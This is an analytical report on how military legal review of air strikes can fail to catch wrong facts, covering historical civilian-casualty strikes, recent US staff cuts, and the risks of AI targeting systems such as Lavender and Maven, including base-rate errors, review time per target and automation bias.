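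In early 2025, Hegseth argued for general staff cuts, promising to put the savings into other military programmes and remove civilian employees who did not meet expectations, Shane (2025) reports in *Cuts to staff, budget will boost military strength, Hegseth says*. This explains the approach to the whole department, but not the decision to shrink the civilian-protection centre in particular. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers had advised him to keep the programme.

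More than a dozen current and former national security personnel also said that the administration had lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and widened the categories of target (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). If they are right, officers closer to the fighting now make more of the decisions. Jones found that lawyers were not always available at those levels of command, so fewer strikes may receive careful legal review.

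### What the changes might do to legal advice

Hegseth's complaint about roadblocks has some academic support. An article in the UCLA Law Review argues that the central role of judge advocates has hindered military operations and disrupted civilian control of the armed forces. *Lawyers on Horseback?*, a reply in the same journal, rejects both charges and argues that judge advocates help ensure that the military follows civilian leaders' wishes on the battlefield.

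When a lawyer doubts a fact, such as whether a brigade's staff is still inside a furniture store, asking for another drone pass delays the strike. If the staff is there, the delay might let them escape. If they have left, it spares the shop and perhaps its neighbours, and keeps the bomb for a real target. Nobody can tell in advance which will happen, so removing lawyers who cause delays also prevents some useful delays.

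Critics fear that the dismissals will discourage the remaining lawyers from raising objections. This is plausible because junior advisers can see what happened to the most senior ones, and Cohen had already described the pressure to say yes. But Huntley's service, Jones's book and Dickinson's study all predate the dismissals, so they cannot show whether lawyers have since become less willing to object. The law still bans interference with a judge advocate's advice.

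According to Defense One, Baker mainly feared that the administration had asked the Justice Department to override military lawyers' advice on strikes against alleged drug smugglers. McPherson raised a problem closer to targeting when he said that the evidence did not support the factual claims the administration had used to justify sending troops to Los Angeles, and that some of those claims came from podcasts and social media. Although that case involved a domestic deployment rather than an air strike, a lawyer who hesitates to question an analyst's assessment will find it harder still to question a factual claim from the president.

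The cuts to civilian-harm staff could affect legal advice more directly. Allam explains that the 2022 programme called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, the kind of information Huntley found missing. An adviser who wants to know how many people sleep in the apartment block beside the furniture store now has fewer specialists to ask. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's civilian harm assessments until the department pushed him out, told Turse that the centre's remaining work had little or no influence on operations. Bryant had inside knowledge of the programme, though he also had reason to defend it.

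Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year. The department acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, not counting deaths in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Rose and Allam put the number of noncombatants killed since the cuts in the hundreds. These totals alone cannot prove the officials' claim, because the United States has also started a war with Iran since the cuts, and how many people a larger staff would have saved depends on how each strike went wrong.

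Rose and Allam report that the reaction to the deaths could lead the department to restore part of the civilian-protection programme. On 4 November 2026, the department also published Semblen's news story *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System*.

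## How did wrong facts pass legal review in earlier strikes?

Legal review can fail to stop a strike based on wrong facts in three ways. The adviser may not ask a question that would expose a weakness in the target packet. The adviser may lack a fact that nobody could have supplied in time. Or the strike may go ahead without review by a legal adviser. The five main strikes discussed here, from 1999 to 2021, all killed civilians through human error. Official investigators concentrated on analysts, aircrews and commanders and recorded little about the lawyers, so any account of what a lawyer's question would have achieved is partly guesswork.

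### Errors a question could have caught

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, which stood about 300 metres away.

George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the mistake to Congress that July. The CIA had the intended target's street address but needed its coordinates. None of the three maps its officer used showed the building, so the officer estimated its position by comparing addresses on nearby streets. Tenet called this technique totally inappropriate for precision targeting. Staff then checked the location against databases of protected sites, but the databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Nobody consulted the American officials who had visited the new embassy.

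Tenet's explanation covered the maps, the databases and the people who checked the target, but not the legal advice. A lawyer probably saw this target, because Tony Montgomery's group at US European Command reviewed every fixed target. The legal question was easy, because an arms procurement headquarters is a military objective. Checking the no-strike list would not have helped. But if the lawyer had asked "How do you know this is the building at that address?", he or she would have learned that the location had been guessed from street numbers. One intelligence officer doubted the location and warned colleagues by telephone before the raid, but the raid went ahead.

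A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal later thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information.

The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 came three days after a suicide bomber killed nearly 200 people outside the airport. American staff believed a white Toyota was carrying explosives for the Afghan branch of Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US charity. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

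The staff had watched the car for about eight hours. In *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor, and Azmat Khan, an investigative reporter who teaches at Columbia, write that the staff interpreted ordinary actions as evidence of a plot. Someone loaded a package into the car "gingerly", the car stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, and someone opened and shut a gate behind it.

An aid worker might do all of these things on a normal day. A legal adviser could have asked whether any of them would have looked different if the driver were innocent, and the answer would have been no. The description of the car added little, because white Toyotas are very common in Kabul. The question might not have stopped the strike, since the staff feared another bombing and believed that people could die if they waited. But the approving officer would have seen how little evidence supported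 the phrase "beyond reasonably certain".

Hathaway and Khan's account of the Kabul investigation does not mention a legal adviser. The Air Force inspector general, Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, among other things, and found no violation of the law. He also reported that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but only to someone looking for one. A lawyer could have asked whether anyone was checking the video for children.

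In other cases, the file itself showed that the evidence was weak. In March 2017, the US-led coalition against Islamic State attacked four sites in Tabqa, Syria. According to Hathaway and Khan, the intelligence on one supposed headquarters consisted of a single report, almost six months old, that an Islamic State security chief had frequented the place. The file warned that there was no video of the target. Staff had nonetheless taken the building off the no-strike list on the grounds that only Islamic State used it. The intelligence on a supposed weapons factory was ten and 28 months old and showed that the building had been a bakery. Reviewers gave final approval two days before the strikes. They would have quickly found the problem if they had asked for the date of the newest evidence. The military later concluded that the attacks on the supposed headquarters and a second one had killed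 ten civilians.

A strike in Mosul in September 2015 killed four civilians after staff mistook two family homes for an Islamic State coordination centre, partly because men outside were opening a gate for cars. Nobody saw any weapons, but the military later explained in its assessment that this was not unusual because fighters often hid them. By that reasoning, unarmed men looked just as suspicious as armed ones. A lawyer could have asked what the staff would expect to see if a family lived there. The assessors thought more video might have shown women and domestic activity.

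### When someone did object

Questions do not always change the outcome. In March 2016, the coalition was considering a strike on a suspected chemical weapons site in a residential part of Mosul. Surveillance video showed ten children playing nearby. The staff decided the children were only passing through and that a night attack would reduce the danger to them. At the validation meeting, one participant disagreed. She knew the local customs about where children were allowed to play and believed these children lived in or near the compound.

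Hathaway and Khan do not say whether the woman who objected was a lawyer. The strike went ahead. The military later accepted as credible a report that the strike had killed ten children, and the New York Times counted 21 dead civilians from one family. The military's assessors concluded that the coalition had fully complied with the law of war.

In early 2017, planners were about to strike a house where they believed Islamic State fighters slept, but then someone saw three children on the roof. The planners sent the packet back. It returned the next day with the children included in the casualty estimate, but it now described the house as a weapons factory. That made the house a more valuable target, which could justify the higher expected harm without approval from above. The Times later found that the strike had killed twelve civilians. It found no evidence of an Islamic State target there,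 though fighters had been sleeping across the street.

A lawyer who sees a revised packet should therefore ask what new evidence supports each change. The planners had good reason to add the children, because someone had seen them. Hathaway and Khan describe no similar observation to support the new label for the house.

### Hawija: the lawyer was in another country

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The staff had identified the factory correctly, but it held far more explosives than they knew. The explosion destroyed much of the surrounding industrial zone and killed at least 70 civilians. American planners had expected no civilian deaths and had listed a shed as the nearest object of concern.

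The Dutch legal adviser for this mission was in Jordan, while the rest of the Dutch targeting staff worked at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar. According to a Dutch government commission's report on the strike (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025), restrictions on sharing intelligence outside the "Five Eyes" (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) kept the adviser out of the centre. The adviser had no part in the targeting process at that time and instead helped write reports after missions.

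In Qatar, two Dutch pilots served as "red card holders", officers with the power to refuse a strike on behalf of their country. They had to check each proposed attack against the law of war and the Dutch rules of engagement, without a lawyer or an intelligence specialist with them. The defence ministry decided in May 2015 to move the legal adviser to Qatar, but the adviser started there at the end of June, more than three weeks after the bombing.

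In October 2014, the Dutch military intelligence service warned the head of the armed forces that Dutch staff at the coalition's headquarters could not see the data behind American intelligence. That month, a Dutch serviceman in Qatar noted that he had to accept the American collateral damage estimates purely on trust, because he was not allowed to see the calculations. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) describes both documents in an addendum to its report. The intelligence service wanted dozens of extra posts and several million euros to fix the problem, but the government had already told parliament how many troops it would send, which left no room for the extra posts.

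An adviser in Qatar might have asked two questions. The first was who would be in the industrial zone at midnight. The red card holders had moved the attack from nine in the evening to midnight, which the commission considered careful. The later hour would protect people who only worked in the zone, but others lived there, including families displaced by the war. The commission concluded that both the Dutch and the American military should have known this, so a lawyer who asked might have got an answer, although the Americans would have had to look for it.

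The second question is how much explosive the factory held. The intelligence services had missed the large quantity, so no one in Qatar could have given the right figure. But not knowing the quantity is worrying when the target is a bomb factory. Doctrine leaves the commander to judge the risk of a secondary explosion from knowledge and experience. The commission found that the American commander knowingly took a risk, with limited intelligence and homes nearby, because car bombs from the factory could kill many people.

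The US Air Force's chief of targets told American investigators that his staff had spent "hours working and reworking this target" to bring the estimated harm low enough for approval, and that this was standard practice in the campaign. A lawyer who sees only the final estimate of zero deaths cannot tell that earlier estimates were higher. Hathaway and Khan do not mention what American legal advisers saw or asked in their account of the strike. They point out that reworking estimates in this way lets everyone avoid blame. The specialist can say the commander wanted a low number, and the commander can say the specialist supplied it.

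Denmark's experience suggests that a lawyer in Qatar would not have been enough. The Danes sent a red card holder, a legal adviser and an intelligence officer there from the start. A Danish officer told the commission that when Denmark refused missions, it was usually because the intelligence officer had judged the evidence too poor. That is one officer's recollection, but it is consistent with the limits of a lawyer's expertise.

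### Kunduz: nobody checked the coordinates

Early on 3 October 2015, an American gunship was supporting Afghan troops who planned to attack a Taliban-held building in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. The crew instead fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). In *Targeting, the Law of War, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice*, US Army lawyers Meier and Hill (2018) retell the US investigation's findings. The coordinates the crew received led to an open field, so they searched for a building that matched the Afghans' description. They chose the hospital, about 400 metres from the real target.

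One crew member noticed that the description also fitted another building, which was the intended target. The crew tried several times to clear up the confusion, but ended up targeting the hospital again. They began firing at 2.08 a.m. MSF contacted US personnel at 2.19, but the firing did not stop until 2.38. The attack killed 42 people, according to MSF.

The hospital was on the no-strike list. That November, General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said the crew had taken off early, without the usual briefing or the list. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram as the target. The staff there had the list but did not notice that the coordinates were on it.

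Meier and Hill mention no legal adviser involved before the strike, only a judge advocate who reviewed the investigation afterwards. If a lawyer was on duty at Bagram, the right question to ask was whether anything at those coordinates was protected, and the headquarters already had the answer. But checking coordinates against a list of protected sites does not require legal training. Any duty officer could have done it, and a headquarters should not depend on a lawyer thinking of it in the last minute.

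The investigators concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but that the failures were unintentional and not war crimes. Sixteen service members received administrative punishments.

### Baghuz: a lawyer raised the alarm afterwards

On 18 March 2019, the Syrian Democratic Forces, a militia allied with the United States, were fighting Islamic State's last holdouts at Baghuz in Syria. They reported that they were under attack and asked for air support. The American ground commander authorised a strike after receiving mistaken confirmation that no civilians were in the area. An analyst watching the scene wrote in a secure chat, "We just dropped on 50 women and children."

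US Central Command later said the attack had killed 16 fighters and four civilians. It did not classify another 60 of the dead as civilians, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms. General Michael Garrett, who reviewed the case for the defence secretary in 2022, concluded that the ground commander had relied on inaccurate information through no fault of his own.

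The special operations task force reportedly treated the strike as self-defence, so the usual targeting process did not apply. Waldman and Paradis (2022) note in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* that the strike surprised staff at the air operations centre in Qatar, although they were watching live drone video of the area. A legal adviser there had no target packet to question. Neither their account nor Hathaway and Khan's mentions a lawyer reviewing the strike beforehand.

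The New York Times reported that after the strike, Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer at the centre, told the units involved to preserve their video, reported a possible war crime and eventually took the matter to Senate staff when he thought the military was not investigating properly. His efforts helped to make the strike public, but a lawyer who learns of a strike only when it happens can do little about the wrong facts behind it.

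Baghuz was not the only such case. An Air Force officer told the Times that by late 2018 about 80% of sorties in the campaign were self-defence strikes. According to Waldman and Paradis, American special forces had also bypassed the normal process in 2017 to bomb the Tabqa Dam, which was on a no-strike list. The task force used three 2,000-pound bombs, although analysts had advised using only low-powered weapons there because a collapse could have drowned tens of thousands of people.

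Some self-defence strikes are plainly necessary, such as the 2018 air strikes that saved about 40 American special operators from roughly 500 attackers in eastern Syria. Waldman and Paradis accept that such strikes are needed and propose automatic audits after any strike that skips the normal process. An audit would come too late for the people killed in that strike, but it would discourage commanders from claiming self-defence just to avoid review.

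### Errors no question would have caught

Questions asked before a strike cannot reveal that someone will enter the target area after the aircraft has released its weapon. In February 2017, the coalition killed a man this way when it attacked an Islamic State vehicle on the road where he was walking. In Hathaway and Khan's records, more than half of the incidents that the military accepted as credible involved such a person, but these incidents accounted for only 10% of the casualties it acknowledged.

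Planning can still reduce the risk of civilians entering the target area unexpectedly. After a strike on a funeral in Mosul killed two civilians, the assessors recommended a second surveillance aircraft to give a wider view. Lawyers could not have learned who would enter the area by questioning the intelligence, but a legal adviser could suggest a second aircraft for the next operation.

In March 2017, an American aircraft bombed a building in the Jadida district of Mosul to kill two snipers on its roof. The building contained explosives, and it collapsed on civilians sheltering on the lower floors. The strike killed at least 101 people in the building and four next door. US investigators said the officer who approved the strike did not know about the civilians and could not have predicted their presence.

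That is convincing for the explosives but less so for the people. The coalition and its Iraqi partners had told residents elsewhere in the city to shelter at home, so drones were less likely to see them. A lawyer could have asked whether people might be inside the building even though the street was empty. There may have been no way to check while Iraqi troops were under fire, but a smaller weapon or a different plan might still have been possible.

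### How common are such mistakes?

These strikes became well known because they killed many people or because journalists uncovered them. Hathaway and Khan looked for patterns in more than 1,300 US military assessments of reports that air strikes had harmed civilians in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan obtained the records by suing the Defense Department. The military judged about 1,100 of the reports not credible and just over 200 credible, meaning that civilian casualties were more likely than not.

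Hathaway, Khan and their research assistants read the credible assessments to find out what had gone wrong, and compared them with Khan's reporting for the Times. That reporting covered the sites of 60 credible incidents and about three dozen others. The causes can overlap, so the percentages do not add up to 100.

| What went wrong | In the military's records | At the sites the Times visited |
|---|---|---|
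| Staff mistook civilians for fighters | 4% of credible cases | 17% of incidents, with nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| Staff did not detect civilians | About a fifth of cases | 37% of credible cases, with nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
| The strike set off other explosions | Nearly a third of acknowledged casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |

The difference in the first row matters most for legal review. Misidentified targets appear to be rare in the military's own records, but they were about four times as common at the sites reporters visited. A legal adviser who relied on the official figures would have trusted the next identification too much. The second row gives advisers a reason to ask about the neighbours as well as the target, because undetected civilians were a factor in many more incidents than misidentification.

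Hathaway and Khan conclude that mistakes were far more common than people generally acknowledge. Their evidence supports this, since the Times verified nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the coalition had admitted. They also think their own count is probably too low, because it includes only cases the military accepted, and reporters found deaths in cases the military had rejected.

The study cannot be used to estimate how often strikes go wrong, because its records start from allegations of harm rather than a list of all strikes. Hathaway and Khan also do not present the visited sites as a random sample. If the Times tended to visit the worst incidents, its percentages would be too high for the campaign as a whole. The study sorts cases by what caused the deaths, not by what a lawyer saw or asked, so it does not show how many errors passed through legal review.

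### Did the military learn from them?

Hathaway and Khan argue that some of these errors were predictable because the military did so little to learn from earlier ones. Fewer than 12% of the credible incidents led to a full investigation. Only a quarter of the assessments included any further review, recommendation or lesson. Military officials visited the site of a strike in only one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in only one other.

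The assessors' main evidence was video that crews had recorded to confirm that they had hit the target. The video often lasted seconds or minutes and could not show people under rubble. In many cases, the unit that carried out the strike also investigated it. For more than half of the reports it judged not credible, the military's reason was that it could find no record of a strike in the area, even though one officer had warned that the strike log was "not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes".

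In November 2016, a task force thought that white bags in a compound near Raqqa contained material for explosives. It hit a truck leaving the compound, saw what looked like a second explosion and took this as proof. It then received approval to attack three buildings. Assessors later found that the apparent second explosion was only an effect of the first blast beside a building, and that the supposed bomb factory was probably a cotton gin. They conceded that two civilians had died, but recommended no full investigation because it would not produce "any new information or lessons learned". Yet a warning about the misleading flash would have been useful to analysts and legal advisers throughout the campaign.

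Without such feedback, legal advisers cannot know how reliable the packets are. A former senior military official told Khan that people inside the military would almost never find out that they had misidentified a target. This may partly explain why the lawyers Craig Jones interviewed so readily trusted the facts about planned targets.

There is some evidence that the military learned from earlier strikes. In 2017, the Army's top lawyer issued guidance to help judge advocates investigate possible violations in targeting, and Meier and Hill use the Kunduz strike to explain it. The Defense Department's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm followed the Kabul strike and Khan's reporting, though the department has since cut much of the staff carrying it out. The abstract of the published version of *“Mistakes” in War* limits the paper's criticism to "the period examined". The records cover only casualty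 assessments, so units may have passed on some lessons in other ways.

The Netherlands took almost ten years to establish what had happened at Hawija. The defence ministry told the commission that it had overwritten video of the damage from the morning after the strike. The video turned up at an air base in March 2025, two months after the commission had published its report. The commission reopened its inquiry and concluded that ministry officials and military personnel had obstructed its search for the truth. *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), from a separate Dutch inquiry into a strike in Mosul, recommended that planners consider how long before an attack the intelligence was last updated.

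## How does an error in automated target identification get through legal review?

In automated target identification, software labels, scores or nominates a person or object as a target. An error gets through legal review most easily when the legal adviser sees only a short conclusion that an analyst has already confirmed. By then, the target packet may not show that software produced the nomination, how old its data were or how carefully the analyst checked them. The error may have originated in the software or with a person whose mistake from years ago the software repeated.

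### From an old record to a legal opinion

In a new version of the furniture store example, an army signals unit used the building for a few months three years ago, and an analyst listed it in a targeting database as a command post. The unit left and the owner reopened the shop, but nobody changed the entry.

The date of the evidence and the reasons for the entry are the first details lost. The full record might show that the entry rests on one month of old intercepts, but software that reads only the category and coordinates treats it like an entry from yesterday. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite a former US target analyst who said that records of Iranian sites had gone years without review, although the rules called for revalidation every three to five years. They argue that AI sped up the use of the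 outdated intelligence behind the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and left less opportunity to check it, though AI did not necessarily create that intelligence.

The software combines the entry with other signs, such as aerials on the roof, vans that arrive after dark, and phones that have also been near a barracks. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls such signs "proxy features". They don't make a building a lawful target, but they often accompany something that does. Suppose the store scores 87 out of 100. Someone who sees only the score can't tell that much of it came from the old entry, or that one of the phones belongs to a shop assistant who visits a brother in the army. The score means an 87% chance that the store is military only if someone has checked that about 87% of buildings with that score turn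 out to be military.

The software then nominates every building that scores above 80 and ranks the list by importance. Maven, the main US system, can list targets of a chosen type and rank them by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Such a ranking can hide uncertainty, because a doubtful command post may appear above a known fuel depot if it would matter more were it real.

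An analyst opens the software's target nomination, recognises the aerials and the vans, and confirms it. Wolf distinguishes between asking whether a nomination looks right and checking it against evidence the software has not used. This analyst has done only the first, but the nomination would be marked "confirmed by analyst" in the same way if they had spent a day talking to informants in the town.

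The packet now reads "assessed command post" and lists imagery, phone data and a database entry as its sources. The entry looks like separate support, but it only repeats the earlier mistake. *Target Selection by Machines*, in Articles of War, explains that NATO's process includes a quality-control step that tests the supporting intelligence before validation. Someone could catch the error at that step by asking for the date of the entry.

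If nobody questions the identification of a reopened shop as a command post, the lawyer checks the no-strike list, doesn't find the shop on it, and advises that a command post is a lawful target. That check adds little because the intelligence directorate builds both the target database and the no-strike lists (Defense One, 2026). Whoever missed the shop's reopening for one has probably missed it for the other.

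The error can persist even after the strike. If the damage report wrongly records the shop as a destroyed command post, engineers might later use its aerials and vans to train software to recognise headquarters.

### Accurate software can be wrong about most of its nominations

Suppose software examines 10,000 buildings in a city, of which 100 are military. It finds 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900.

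| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Civilian | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The software classifies 9,891 buildings correctly, or 98.9% of them. Yet 99 of the 189 buildings it nominates as targets, or 52%, are civilian. A lawyer who hears "98.9% accurate" may expect only about one nomination in ninety to be wrong. The accuracy figure is high mainly because the software correctly rules out thousands of ordinary homes and shops, which lawyers never review.

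The share of wrong nominations also depends on where staff use the software. If 1,000 of the 10,000 buildings were military, the same software would find 900 of them and wrongly flag 90 civilian buildings, so only 9% of its nominations would be wrong. A test around army bases could make the software look far more reliable than it would be in an ordinary town.

Raising the score needed for a nomination reduces false alarms but misses more real targets. In one of Wolf's examples, almost everyone who shows every expected feature is a real target, but half of the real targets don't show them all. Accepting people who show 90% of the features finds more of those targets but also flags more civilians. A commander who wants a longer list has a reason to lower the required score, and a lawyer who reads one packet at a time can't see that it was lowered.

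Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target covers these earlier choices as well as the final human check. He suggests measuring how often the chosen features lead to false alarms as a possible first precaution. Without that figure, nobody can judge whether a slower or stricter method would save enough civilians to justify its military disadvantages.

### Lavender, and what the Israeli military denies

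The best-known example of scoring people is Lavender, an Israeli system for intelligence on Gaza. The magazine +972 described it in April 2024, based on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), the sources said Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives from photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and at one point its list reportedly included as many as 37,000 people.

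The training data also included some civil defence workers. If the people who prepared the data labelled these workers as operatives, the software could have learned to treat a rescuer's pattern of calls and movements as a sign of a fighter. The error would then affect every later score, but an analyst reviewing one name would not see it.

Ynetnews reports that the military approved extensive use of Lavender after the intelligence unit checked a random sample and concluded that the system was 90% accurate. If that means 90% of the people on the list were operatives, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 who were not. If it means Lavender correctly classified 90% of all the people it scored, the share of wrong names on the list could be much higher, as in the example of the buildings. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI,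 describes the figure as a 10% misidentification rate that the military reportedly considered tolerable.

According to +972's account, which Wolf uses as an illustration without assuming it is true, the reviewer checked only that the person was male, because Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no known female operatives. This check would remove women from the list but could not catch a man wrongly identified as an operative, such as a rescuer with a high score.

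The Israel Defense Forces deny the central claims. In a statement updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says it is "completely false" that Lavender and another system, Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel"), autonomously select targets, or that the military uses them to strike targets unlawfully. It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts connect existing intelligence about operatives. The IDF says an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike, and that neither system may be the sole basis for identifying a target. In an earlier statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the IDF also denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

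Fortune could not verify the accounts of +972's sources. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says early reports that people had only seconds to review Lavender's suggestions were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, it attributes the system's use to the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the main risk came from a decision about how much doubt to tolerate, and that decision affected every name on the list.

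Even if the denials are accurate, the kind of error described above could still occur. The IDF says that Habsora suggests buildings for analysts to research because they are more likely to have a military connection. Such a suggestion could contribute to confirmation bias, even in an analyst ordered to examine the building independently. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. According to two former senior military leaders cited by the NZ Herald, an internal audit found that some of the military's Arabic-language systems misunderstood slang. The Jerusalem Post reports that senior officers also debated whether the systems' recommendations received enough scrutiny.

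Supporters of the Israeli process point to the checks that follow automated identification. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, call the software only "a very preliminary" part of targeting, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Mimran writes in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War* that legal advisers later verify the factual claims about a target as well as the legality of attacking it. That would be a much larger role than accepting the facts from intelligence staff.

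Mimran has served in the reserves as an operational legal adviser to the head of Israel's southern command, but he does not explain how the advisers verify the facts or how often they reject a target. The IDF's statement says that the relevant professionals receive the intelligence and give their input, and that commanders weigh legal considerations. It does not say that lawyers verify facts. In 2023, officials told The Jerusalem Post that AI had made mistakes much rarer. The newspaper also reported that intelligence and legal officers had known of the risk to civilians and approved it in most cases where strikes killed civilians in the 2022 and 2023 Gaza conflicts. Those lawyers were weighing expected deaths, which is different from discovering that an analyst has misidentified a target.

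### What an independent reviewer would change

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 packets identify the target wrongly. A lawyer who checks the facts independently and catches half of these errors leaves 25, while one who takes the facts as given leaves all 50. The deferential lawyer may still catch a mistake of law or an excessive risk to people nearby.

If a second reviewer independently caught half of the remaining 25 errors, 12 or 13 would be left. If two more people signed off after looking at the same summary, nearly 50 might still be left, because whatever misled the first person would mislead them too. A commander who sees approvals from an analyst, an intelligence officer and a lawyer can't tell from the signatures whether the three checked independently or relied on the same summary.

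Independent review can also delay action against real targets. If the reviewer wrongly doubted 5% of the 950 correct packets, the staff would have to recheck about 48 real targets, and some might escape in the meantime. These percentages are invented, and the right amount of checking depends on how common errors actually are. An adviser who knew the real error rate for a kind of nomination would have a much better idea of when to ask questions.

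### Maven and the time for each target

The Maven Smart System is software that the US military uses for intelligence and targeting, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition software finds possible targets in drone or satellite pictures and marks each with a yellow box. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels. A user can then compare the available weapons and aircraft, order a strike and watch the result, all in the same system.

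In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS presents this as a productivity gain and says Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. But its evidence is mainly about speed and staffing, and matching the earlier cell's performance does not by itself show how many identifications were correct.

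Maven also uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and can find patterns across thousands of detections. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that these models can present false information as fact. A fluent paragraph about the furniture store could persuade a lawyer more easily than a score of 87, even if both came from the same outdated entry.

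BISI's *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems* reports that Maven also evaluates the legal grounds for strikes before a person sees the options. CSIS's much more detailed account does not mention such a function. If Maven does have it, the software would apply the law to facts it had selected, and a lawyer might receive both the facts and a draft legal conclusion from the software.

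Public information about how US forces used Maven in the war with Iran is limited. In March 2026, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) described the nature and extent of that use as unclear. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that month that humans always make the final decision on a target. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and its protections for civilians.

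The pace is better known. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before the system existed. If ten lawyers shared 1,000 targets and all worked for the full 24 hours, each target would get

10 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes.

With five lawyers on duty at a time in twelve-hour shifts, each would have 7.2 minutes per target to read the packet, question the analyst, consider the risk to civilians and brief the commander.

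The number of lawyers is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that every review took place on the day. Staff prepare many targets long before a war, and lawyers may have already spent hours on some of them. Fourteen minutes is then plenty to confirm that a site is still an airbase. For a building like the furniture store, the facts behind an early review may be out of date, and fourteen minutes may only be enough to notice that the newest image is from last year.

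As a campaign goes on, more of the targets are likely to be new. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. That is roughly 400 a day after the first day, which would give the same ten lawyers 36 minutes for each. O'Connor also reports that former officials worry the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up. Woodcock and Dorsey say the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, which would give ten lawyers 36 seconds for each.

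The general in charge of Army Futures Command recalled in Breaking Defense (2021) that the lawyer "always got a say" when officers gathered around a map to discuss a strike in Afghanistan. He warned that officers would not have even 30 seconds for that conversation in a highly automated war.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot legally use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping required precautions. Wolf accepts that slowing an operation is a military disadvantage that can affect which precautions are feasible. Both points can hold, since a missile launcher that is about to fire may justify a very short check, while a commander who wants to reach 1,000 targets by midnight could wait until the next day to check the furniture store.

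### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

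Each participant decided ten times whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds, and the researchers partly hid some of the features. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

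In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 20 of 516 decisions, or 3.9%. The public did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0%. Those totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the rate in the researchers' statistical model was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

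This is encouraging, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public managed 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the study can't show that military training caused it.

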